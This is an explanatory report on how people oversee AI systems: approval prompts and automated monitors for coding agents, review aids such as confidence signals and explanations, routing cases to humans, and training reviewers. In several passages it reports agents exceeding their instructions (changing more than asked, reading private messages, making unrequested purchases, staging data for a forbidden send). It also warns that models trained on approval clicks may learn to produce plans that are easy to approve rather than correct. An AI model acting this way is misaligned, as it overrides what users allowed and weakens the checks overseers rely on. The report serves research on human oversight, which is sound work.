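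Experienced users thus seem to move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. Some of the increase in interruptions probably occurs because users who have switched off the approval prompts can no longer refuse a bad action when asked and have to interrupt instead. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, reposted by The Greek Courier) adds that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may just have been adjusting the settings to their taste. People who disliked the agent had presumably also stopped using it long before their 750th session.

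The interruption rate does not show whether users stop the right actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than the developer had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. People on the loop seem to step in mainly to correct the direction of the work, and less to prevent risky actions.

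Many people may not watch their agents work at all. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, and found that they rarely monitored an agent as it worked. Instead, they gave it small tasks and looked at the result. Checking the result can be a sensible way to find faulty code, but it happens too late to stop an agent from deleting a database.

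### Reviewing plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users see a plan once, before they have grown tired of clicking, and it concerns something they have opinions about. Plans also tend to be easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that plans and file edits come with the most informative displays, while most prompts for commands show a single raw line.

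The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that people are willing to disagree with an agent when the question is worth their time. It doesn't measure how often users find plans dangerous, since they may reject a plan just to ask for a better one. Plans also probably deserve rejection more often than commands do.

Users who review only an agent's plan will miss any departure from it. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed put a lot of effort into planning, then often treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent did.

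Reviewing an agent's actions step by step can fail even when the user reads every word. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless unless the user remembers where the file came from.

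One compromise is to check the agent's work at a few points along the way. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, chose these points by weighing the time a check takes against the time needed to redo work after an undetected error. In their experiment with 48 participants, 81% preferred this to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The experiment did not compare it with approving every step. The researchers were considering agents that failed most long tasks. With a more reliable agent, the same calculation would put the checks further apart.

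### Asking less often

If people can read only a few prompts carefully, an agent could ask for approval only before actions that can't be undone. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files, so they can reverse a bad edit, but they may not be able to recover a deleted database. This approach fits how people already review requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

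Some irreversible actions look mild. Nearly all respondents (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access, yet an agent that reads a confidential file can later put its contents in a message, and that disclosure cannot be undone. Among the seven types of action in the survey by Wu and colleagues, connecting to the internet or other outside services was the one developers most often approved without close review. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who became more likely to approve with each prompt, and concluded that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

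Users could also decide in advance what an agent may do. In one group of Yan's experiment, participants set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions as the agent worked. This group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked about every action. Most of the overreach that got through did so because participants approved it when the agent asked. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

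Another option is to let the agent decide when to ask. On the most complex tasks in Anthropic's February study, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to jc-aiwiki. Developers seem to want this, since 57% of those Wu and colleagues surveyed wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Asking can prevent misunderstandings that the agent detects, but an agent is unlikely to ask when it is confidently wrong. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said the agent's explanations were wrong about a tenth of the time and still sounded very confident.

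### Automated approval

Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, sorts actions before anyone sees them. In the original version, as Anthropic described it, actions that only read files go ahead, and so do edits inside the project, because the user can review and reverse them later. A second model examines most other actions in two stages. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully about any action the first flags, which removes most false alarms but also lets a larger number of dangerous actions through. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action.

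When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

In a test, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that the company examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up" a set of changes has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant, so asking them a short question in these cases could provide information that the check lacks.

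Other companies have made similar changes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for OpenAI's Codex in which a separate agent reviews actions that would cross the boundary of a restricted workspace. Sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that the check at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption to the user. GitHub (2026) offers a mode called Autopilot, in which agents approve their own actions. By 12 November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

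Returning hard cases to a person works only if the person decides them well. In another group of Yan's experiment, an automated check allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven cases of overreach, but participants approved 46% of the overreach. They blocked no more of it than people who were asked to approve every action, though they answered eight fewer prompts. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since most participants were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight. But nearly half also let it read recent private messages or buy things they had not asked for.

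Anthropic does not let users approve the worst actions with a simple click. Auto mode's check is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to outside parties, so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic also still recommends that people review changes to important live systems themselves. In its earlier article, the company conceded that auto mode is arguably a step back for someone who reads every prompt carefully, but many people who believe they do this may be wrong.

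### Rebuilding the prompt around the person

Mitchell and colleagues argue that companies have designed approval around when an agent needs permission rather than what a person can pay attention to. They therefore reject the conclusion that people are simply bad at overseeing agents. If they are right, the tester experiment measured a poor interface as much as human ability.

The agent could finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. At risky moments, the interface could prompt the reviewer to state the assumption behind the approval. Employers could plant errors to test reviewers, and give anyone who misses one a break or a different task. They could also assign review to someone who does not benefit from a quick approval, because a programmer who wants the task finished is badly placed to stop the agent.

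Mitchell and colleagues also worry about developers using approvals as training data. A tired user's click would then count as a sign of good work, and the next model may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve rather than correct.

Some evidence suggests that better prompts help. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Volunteers who saw a short description of the action approved 55% of unsafe requests. The rate fell to 32.5% when they saw the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps, and to 24% when the prompt also stated the combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoices. The last improvement could be due to chance. The median decision also took 33 seconds instead of 16, so a hundred such prompts would take nearly an hour. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, which gave participants a good reason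 to keep reading the prompts.

When danger is rare, a redesigned approval prompt would have to do far better than today's to compete with the automated check. Planted errors could be used to test whether it does. Anthropic's experiment in effect used one per person, and an employer could repeat it with its own staff, on their own projects and with a better interface. However, Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance.

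The two approaches can also be combined. Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks among their own proposals, to save human attention for decisions that need judgment. A company could leave hundreds of routine commands to software and have a rested colleague, who did not request the agent's work, review the few that could do lasting damage. None of these experiments measured how often such a colleague would catch a rare dangerous command.

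## Interface and routing methods that help people review AI output

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers approved fewer of an agent's unsafe requests when the prompt showed the action's consequences. Designers have tried many such aids for reviewers of AI output. Some show the system's confidence or explain its answer, some make reviewers think before they see the answer, and some select which answers reviewers see.

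An aid can change reviewers' decisions without improving them. Suppose the clinic's screen shows, next to every dose, that the model scored 92% on a medical exam. Doctors who see this may accept more of the model's answers, right and wrong alike. If the screen instead shows that this patient's last kidney test was abnormal, doctors have a reason to reject this dose and no new reason to reject any other. Results vary a good deal across trials of these aids, and much of the variation seems to depend on whether the aid changes how much reviewers trust the model or gives them information about the case.

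A simple way to tell the two effects apart is to compare how often reviewers accept right answers with how often they accept wrong ones. An aid that only increases trust raises both rates and leaves the gap about the same.

### Confidence signals

A confidence signal shows how likely a particular answer is to be right. Systems that predict a single outcome usually also produce a probability, but Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that a reliable figure is still hard to compute for a language model. One method is to ask the model the same question many times and measure how often its answers agree. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, did this at Google DeepMind with a model that checks whether AI-written sentences are accurate. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the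 most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as the confidence score. The scores were fairly well calibrated. But 50 runs take about 50 times as much computing as one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will still get a high confidence score.

Reviewers also have to use the confidence that an AI displays. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with AI, and the displayed confidence only weakly predicted whether they switched to the AI's answer. *Learning to Trust* (2026) suggests that practice helps. Participants saw only an AI's confidence and predicted whether its answer was right. They improved over repeated rounds, even when the confidence was systematically too high or too low, or when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. Reviewers who seldom find out whether an answer was right, such as a doctor who rarely learns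 whether a dose was correct, get little of this practice.

Other models can also supply the confidence signal. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this approach with 72 physicians. Each physician judged six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors that the researchers had planted. The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group first saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests, then saw each recommendation with a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light, both based on the average judgment of three language models from different families. A red light meant low confidence, according to the trial's entry on DecenTrialz.

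Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit is probably real but could be small. All the physicians had at least ten hours of training in using language models, according to the registration details on ClinicalTrialsFinder, so the signals seem to have provided a benefit beyond that of the training.

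The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show which one helped. The traffic light is more likely to have helped because, unlike the general accuracy figure, it changes from case to case.

A red light was also more likely to mark a real error in the trial, where half the answers were wrong, than it would be in a clinic, where errors would be rarer. Suppose the light turns red for 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. When half the answers are wrong, seven in eight red lights mark a real error. If only one answer in ten is wrong, then among 1,000 answers the light turns red for 70 wrong ones and 90 right ones, so more than half the red lights are false alarms. The light would still be useful, since a doctor who checked those 160 answers closely would see 70 of the 100 errors, but doctors who get used to false alarms may stop checking.

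Planted errors may also be easier for other models to spot than natural ones. If ChatGPT wrongly gives the usual adult dose because that dose appears in most of the medical text it was trained on, three models trained on similar text may well agree with it and turn the light green.

### Explanations

Explanations meant to help reviewers find the faulty step in an AI's reasoning sometimes only make them more confident. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, but the explanation made them more confident. The researchers had told them that the AI's past accuracy was about 76%, and they would have done much better by copying its answers.

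*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured how explanations affect whether people accept right and wrong AI advice. The researchers asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars to judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw each car's photographs and specifications, along with an overall verdict from GPT-5.1, which was right three-quarters of the time. Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, some saw written explanations, and some saw both.

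| What the screen showed | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| With separate verdicts and explanations | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Participants accepted right advice 67.8% of the time with the plainest screen and 77.4% with the richest, but their rejection of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. The gap between how often they accepted right and wrong advice barely changed, from about 12 percentage points to 13. They became more accurate because they agreed more often with a system that was usually right. If they behaved the same way with a worse system, the richer screen would still raise their accuracy as long as the system was right more than about 47% of the time. A company that measured only overall accuracy could conclude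 that its explanations were helping people catch errors when they were causing people to miss more of them.

The fall in rejection between those two screens could be due to chance. The evidence that separate verdicts reduce rejection is somewhat firmer. When Mishra and colleagues pooled the groups with and without explanations, showing separate verdicts reduced rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%.

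The harm came from cars on which the two verdicts agreed, where showing them cut the rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25%. Showing them had little effect when they disagreed. Participants apparently treated agreement as confirmation, but the researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was right equally often whether or not the two verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they were not independent evidence. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for the system's reliability. That would work only if conflict predicted errors, which it did not in their experiment.

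Explanations did better in a trial with 101 American radiologists, reported by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist assessed 20 real cases with images. One group worked without AI. Each of the other groups saw one kind of GPT-4 output: a plain diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a plain diagnosis.

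However, the reasoning does not seem to have made wrong diagnoses easier to reject. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the plain version 30.6% of the time. Part of the advantage came from more accurate advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when asked to reason step by step and in 75% when asked for a plain diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this difference, but not a significant one in the cases where all three versions were equally right or equally wrong.

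The list of five was clearly worse. When its first diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed that diagnosis 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diseases looks complete, so doctors stop considering diseases not on it. This result is a good reason to test a display before relying on it, even if it lists alternatives, which is ordinary medical practice and sounds like a way to keep an open mind.

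### Evidence that the reviewer can check

The explanations in the used-car study described how the system had reached its verdict and added no new fact about the car. A reviewer can learn more from evidence that exists independently of the system, such as a laboratory result or a passage in a reference book. Whether people look at such evidence depends partly on where it is. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people opened the sources behind an AI answer only 10–28% of the time when they had to follow a link. In the paper's own experiment, 208 people judged whether to use an AI's verdict on eight factual claims, with two evidence documents one click away in the same window. Sixty-four per cent opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

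Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, a gap of 37 points. The type of explanation did not reliably change this gap. But 83% of those who got no explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55–57% of those who got one, so some people seem to have read the explanation instead of the evidence.

Everyone in this experiment had access to the evidence, so the experiment does not prove that the evidence caused the gap. Jain and colleagues provide a better test, since they compared ten forms of help for people checking AI-written sentences. Showing the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation led people to rely too much on the AI. Search results and relevant quotations, shown without the AI's opinion of them, helped when the AI was right and did not hurt when it was wrong.

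Citations in a finished answer are less neutral evidence because the system selected them to support its conclusion. This may be why passages that seemed to support a wrong answer so easily misled physicians who used CORA.

### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing is interface design that makes people think before they accept an answer, since on-screen evidence only helps reviewers who think about it. The idea comes from medicine, where hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgments. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. They argued that people rarely study each explanation and instead decide whether to follow the system based on their general impression of it.

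One study tested three designs for presenting AI advice. In the first, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then revise it. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. The AI was simulated and failed to identify that ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

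| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient when the AI had missed it, though they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that people in the forcing designs lost the benefit of some good advice. By the accuracy formula, they were right in roughly 67% of the cases where the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who just saw an explanation. The gap between how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice still grew, from about 8 points to 19, so forcing helped people tell the two apart and didn't only make them more suspicious.

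Participants tended to dislike the designs that protected them best. Those who enjoy hard thinking also benefited more, so cognitive forcing may be least helpful to the reviewers who need it most. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of ways to improve reliance on AI, found mixed results overall but listed cognitive forcing among the few methods with positive effects.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) reported less encouraging results in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November. They asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students, more than a third of them students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Participants were told at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but the researchers made its accuracy fall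 from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten, and zero on the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's verdict before answering. The other half had to answer first and could revise their answer after seeing the verdict.

Physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Answering before seeing the AI's verdict did not help. In the last block, 52% of the final answers from physicians who answered first were correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the verdict first. Their initial answers had not become less accurate as the AI failed, so they were abandoning correct answers to agree with it. Physicians would have done better by copying the AI in the first block and ignoring it in the other three.

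Few physicians noticed that the AI had become less reliable. Six of the 48 mentioned it after the experiment, and only 18 did even when the researchers asked about changes. The physicians' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the reported 96% accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the system. The traffic-light trial also began by showing physicians a general accuracy figure, which is another reason to test that cue separately.

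The heart-sound result has limits. Real systems seldom go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording. The mismatch was meant as an extra warning sign, but it may have confused people and affected the two groups differently. The physicians also had no patient to examine.

People had more to check in the meal task than in the heart-sound task. With the meals, the AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who had already noticed the bread could see that the AI had missed it. In the heart-sound trial, the AI gave a one-word verdict. A physician who heard a murmur and then read "normal" could replay the recording but could not check the AI's reasons. Forcing makes people look harder, which helps only when the AI's output contains something they can check. This explanation is a guess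 from two studies that also differ in many other ways, but a trial could test it by giving physicians a recording marked to show where the AI detects a murmur.

The order of answers can still matter. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. But answering first can also make people reluctant to change their minds. In the medical records that Campagner and colleagues collected, doctors whose first answer was wrong often kept it even when the AI was correct. A clinic with a very accurate model could therefore do worse overall if it requires doctors to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion.

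Forcing a single doctor to think harder is also a poor way to detect a failing system. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect failures because they can follow results across many patients. For instance, a hospital could run 20 recordings with known diagnoses through the system every morning. A system that was still 96% accurate would get about one wrong, while one that had slipped to 60% would get about eight.

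### Sending the right cases to a person

Routing means deciding which cases a person reviews. One example is automated approval of coding agents' commands, which passes some decisions back to the user. In selective prediction, a model answers only when it is sure enough and otherwise abstains. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces work on selective prediction to a 1970 paper by Chow on the trade-off between errors and abstentions. A model that abstains more often should make fewer mistakes on the cases it answers, but it leaves more work for people.

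Selective prediction considers only how reliable the model is. Learning to defer also considers the person who would take over. The system learns from past cases for which it has the right answer, the model's answer and the person's answer. If *m* is the model's chance of error on a particular case, *h* is the person's chance of error on the same case, and *r* is the cost of the review, the case should go to the person when

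*m* > *h* + *r*.

The left side is the expected loss if the model decides, and the right side is the expected loss if the person does. The deployer has to express the cost of review in errors so that the two can be added. If an error does harm worth 1,000 and a review costs 15, then *r* is 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of getting a dose wrong because the patient's kidney trouble appears only in a scanned letter, while the doctor, who has read the letter, has an 8% chance. The doctor should decide, being much less likely to make a mistake. Now suppose that for a rare combination of drugs the model has a 40% chance of error and the doctor 45%. Selective prediction would send this case to the doctor because the model is unsure. Learning to defer would leave it with the model because the doctor would probably do worse. A pharmacist would be a better choice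 than either, and researchers have extended learning to defer to choose among several experts.

The rule is hard to apply because few clinics have records that show how often a doctor errs on each kind of case, and *h* can change when the doctor is tired or new to the job. Many systems therefore just send people the cases on which the model is least confident.

Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. If its confidence scores help predict errors, the 100 cases with the lowest scores might include 30 of those errors. Suppose also that a reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong answers they see and makes 5% of the right ones wrong.

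| | No review | Review everything | Review the least certain 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases a person reads | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors corrected | 0 | 30 | 18 |
| Errors introduced | 0 | 47.5 | 3.5 |
| Errors at the end | 50 | 67.5 | 35.5 |

In this example, reviewing everything gives worse results than reviewing nothing, because most of the answers are already right. Routing gives better results with a tenth of the effort. It may also help reviewers stay alert, since nearly a third of the cases they see are wrong, rather than one in twenty.

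The other 20 errors are among the 900 cases that nobody sees. The model makes these errors with confidence, and no improvement in the reviewer's screen will catch them. The clinic can estimate how many there are by having someone check a random sample of those cases, but a small sample gives little reassurance, since about a third of samples of 50 would contain no errors. Sampling is also the main protection against a malfunction like the one in the heart-sound trial, because a model that fails without becoming less confident will not send more cases than usual to a person.

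Jain and colleagues tested routing on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Their fact-checking model judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while even the majority verdict of several raters recruited online was right for 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or less, the majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using the raters' verdicts for these sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

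By these figures, the 280 sentences that raters checked included about 111 of the model's 236 errors, and the other 125 or so were in sentences that nobody checked. The raters' work produced roughly 30 more correct verdicts. At five or six ratings per sentence and 25 ratings an hour, each extra correct verdict took about two hours of work. That may be worthwhile for a medical claim but hardly for a film review. The researchers also picked a cut-off that gave one of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones would probably be a little smaller.

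How cases are routed affects what reviewers should see. The model's verdict is usually worth following across all the sentences, but on the 280 uncertain ones it is less accurate than the raters' own judgment, so showing it encourages them to adopt worse answers. When raters saw search results and quotations without the model's verdict, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

As the raters got better with practice, the search results stopped helping them, and displays that pushed them towards the AI's verdict became harmful. A clinic that chose its display by testing new staff could therefore have the wrong one a few months later.

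## Training people who work with AI and keeping their skills

The raters who checked Gemini's sentences got better just by doing the work. Employers and schools usually want people to be competent before they start, so they run courses. Article 4 of the EU AI Act also gives organisations a legal reason to support this learning. A course can explain how AI works in general, teach people where a particular system fails, or train them in habits of checking, and each of these affects a reviewer's work differently.

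### What a course can teach

A general lesson on AI would teach a doctor that a language model produces likely text and can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact. This is useful to know, but it applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help the doctor tell which of two recommended doses is right. General knowledge can therefore change how much people trust a system without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. It doesn't always make them more careful, either. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* describes a 2023 experiment by Pinski and colleagues in which people who read instructions about AI delegated decisions to it 14.1 percentage points more often. The extra trust was not a problem in that experiment, because the AI improved people's results on average.

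Reviewers should come across more errors if they know where their particular system fails. Suppose a clinic's model recommends 1,000 doses, 100 of them wrong, and 60 of the wrong ones are among the 200 doses for patients with weak kidneys. A doctor who has time to check 200 doses and picks them at random will come across about 20 errors. A doctor who has learned that the model doesn't account for kidney function will check the kidney patients' doses and come across 60. But this knowledge goes out of date. If the developer fixes the kidney problem in the next version, the doctor may keep checking kidney patients while the remaining errors are elsewhere.

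Habits of checking stay useful for longer, because opening the blood results before accepting a dose is sensible whichever model recommended it. They also help a person who suspects an error to correct it. But checking works only if the person has something to check the answer against, and the time and medical knowledge to do it.

### A text, a workshop and a set of examples

Researchers have tested all of this content, though rarely one part at a time. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave Estonian pupils a text about ChatGPT. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a workshop in a French school. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) taught people about one system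 through examples of its successes and failures.

| | Estonian text | French workshop | Onboarding by example |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36 pupils aged 18–19 | 116 pupils, typically aged 13–15 | Adults recruited online |
| How the groups were formed | At random | Whole classes, by timetable | Different recruits in each group |
| Teaching | A text, read for about 4 minutes | Two hours, partly group practice | A series of examples with feedback |
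| Test | 8 maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers | 6 science problems with a chatbot, two days later | 20 blurred road photos, or 15 quiz questions |
| Result | No reliable fall in accepting wrong answers, and more right answers rejected | Fewer poor prompts accepted, more follow-up questions, slightly better scores | Better on the photos, no change on the quiz |

The Estonian text explained that ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, showed screenshots of its mistakes and gave tips for using it. Pupils in the control group read only a short general introduction. All the pupils then saw eight puzzles meant for pupils four or five years younger, each with an answer from ChatGPT. Half of the answers were wrong. Overall, pupils accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers. Those who had read the full text accepted 48.7% and the control group accepted 55.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.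 The text had a clearer but unwelcome effect on how pupils judged right answers, as its readers rejected 36.8% of them, compared with 19.1% in the control group.

Pupils who read about ChatGPT's limitations accepted 63.2% of right answers and 48.7% of wrong ones, a gap of about 15 points, compared with 25 points in the control group. With 36 pupils, the narrower gap may be due to chance, but the trial found no evidence that the reading helped pupils identify wrong answers. The trial was also too small to rule out a benefit, as the true effect on accepting wrong answers could plausibly be anything from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13.

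Doubting ChatGPT's answers did little to help pupils who couldn't solve the puzzle themselves. Pupils rejected 69 wrong answers but found the right answer in only 22 of those cases. Puppart and Aru attribute overreliance to fast thinking, because pupils who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers. But these pupils also rejected more right answers, so they seem to have been more likely to reject ChatGPT's answers in general.

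In the French workshop, students first heard how language models work and fail, then practised in small groups. They received a goal and a prompt, guessed whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. In the test, each science problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information that the chatbot needed. Students from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the control group. Their final work averaged 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 for the control group.

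They also seemed to judge the chatbot's answers better, since their verdicts depended more on whether the prompt was good. This evidence is indirect because Clerc and colleagues did not collect the chats, to protect students' privacy, and so could not compare each verdict with the answer the student saw.

The timetable decided which classes attended the workshop, and the researchers had no measure of students' ability in science beforehand. If a strong class was free that week, that could explain part of the difference in scores. The researchers also analyzed the results as if students had been assigned individually, although classmates share teachers and influence each other, so the small difference in final scores is less certain than it appears. The difference in follow-up questions is harder to attribute to these problems because it is large.

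Several things could explain why the workshop changed behaviour and the text did not. The workshop was nearly 30 times as long. Its students practised the skills the test measured, but on other topics, whereas the Estonian pupils read about ChatGPT's flaws and had to work out for themselves what to do about them. The tests also differed. A French student could spot a poor prompt by comparing it with the exercise sheet, and could ask the chatbot again. An Estonian pupil saw a screenshot of a finished answer and had to follow or redo the mathematics to find the mistake. If the tests account for most of the difference, two hours of prompting practice would not have helped the Estonian pupils much. A trial that assigned both lessons at random and then set both tests could show how much of the difference comes from the tests.

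Short texts sometimes work. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a brief warning that a model did worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. The warning indicated when to be suspicious, which a list of ChatGPT's general limitations can't do when every question is the same kind of puzzle. But Puppart and Aru also cite a five-minute text on AI literacy, tested by Morrill and Noetel, that reduced both overreliance and underreliance, so the difference between general and specific content doesn't fully explain why some texts work.

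### Learning where one system fails

Mozannar and colleagues used software to find groups of similar cases in which people tended to rely on the AI when they shouldn't, or to ignore it when it would have helped. A language model then described each group, for example as clear, uncongested highways at night. In each lesson, participants judged an example, found out whether they and the AI had been right, and then read the rule for that group and saw more examples from it. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

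One task was to decide whether a blurred photo taken from a car contained a traffic light. The AI alone was right 79.0% of the time and people alone 78.5%. People who used the AI without taking the lessons scored 77.2%, and those who took the lessons first scored 82.6%.

Everyone, including the people without lessons, had read a fact sheet that gave the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on various kinds of photo, for example 62% when there were one to four traffic lights and 90% when there were more than five. But someone trying to find out whether a photo contains a traffic light can't make much use of an accuracy figure that depends on how many there are. The lessons described groups of photos by things people could see, and had them practise on real examples.

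Simpler lessons, with examples and feedback but no written rules, brought accuracy to 80.4%. Mozannar and colleagues argue that the full lessons must therefore have taught more than familiarity with the task. They may be right, but 80.4% and 82.6% are too close to tell apart with about 50 people in each group.

The method did not help people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. They scored 75.0% without the lessons and 74.4% with them. People alone got only 52.8% right and the model 72.9%, so even someone who knew where the model was weak would often have had no better answer. Some of GPT-3.5's one-sentence explanations also indicated that it could not answer, which gave people a reason to doubt it without any lesson. Mozannar and colleagues mention both the gap in ability and the explanations. In workplaces too, teaching people a system's weak spots helps only where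 they can do better than the system.

Feedback probably matters because people can't easily tell on their own whether AI has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. The chatbot made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated its influence higher than did students whose accuracy had not changed, so feeling influenced did not tell students whether the chatbot had helped or harmed their accuracy. The study had no comparison group without the lecture, so it can't show what the lecture contributed. Hayden and colleagues recommend following such practice with a teacher-led discussion, which would at least tell the 26 students that their accuracy had fallen.

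### Physicians with 20 hours of training

The Lahore University of Management Sciences team that ran the traffic-light trial has also tested physicians after a much longer, 20-hour course. The course covers what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

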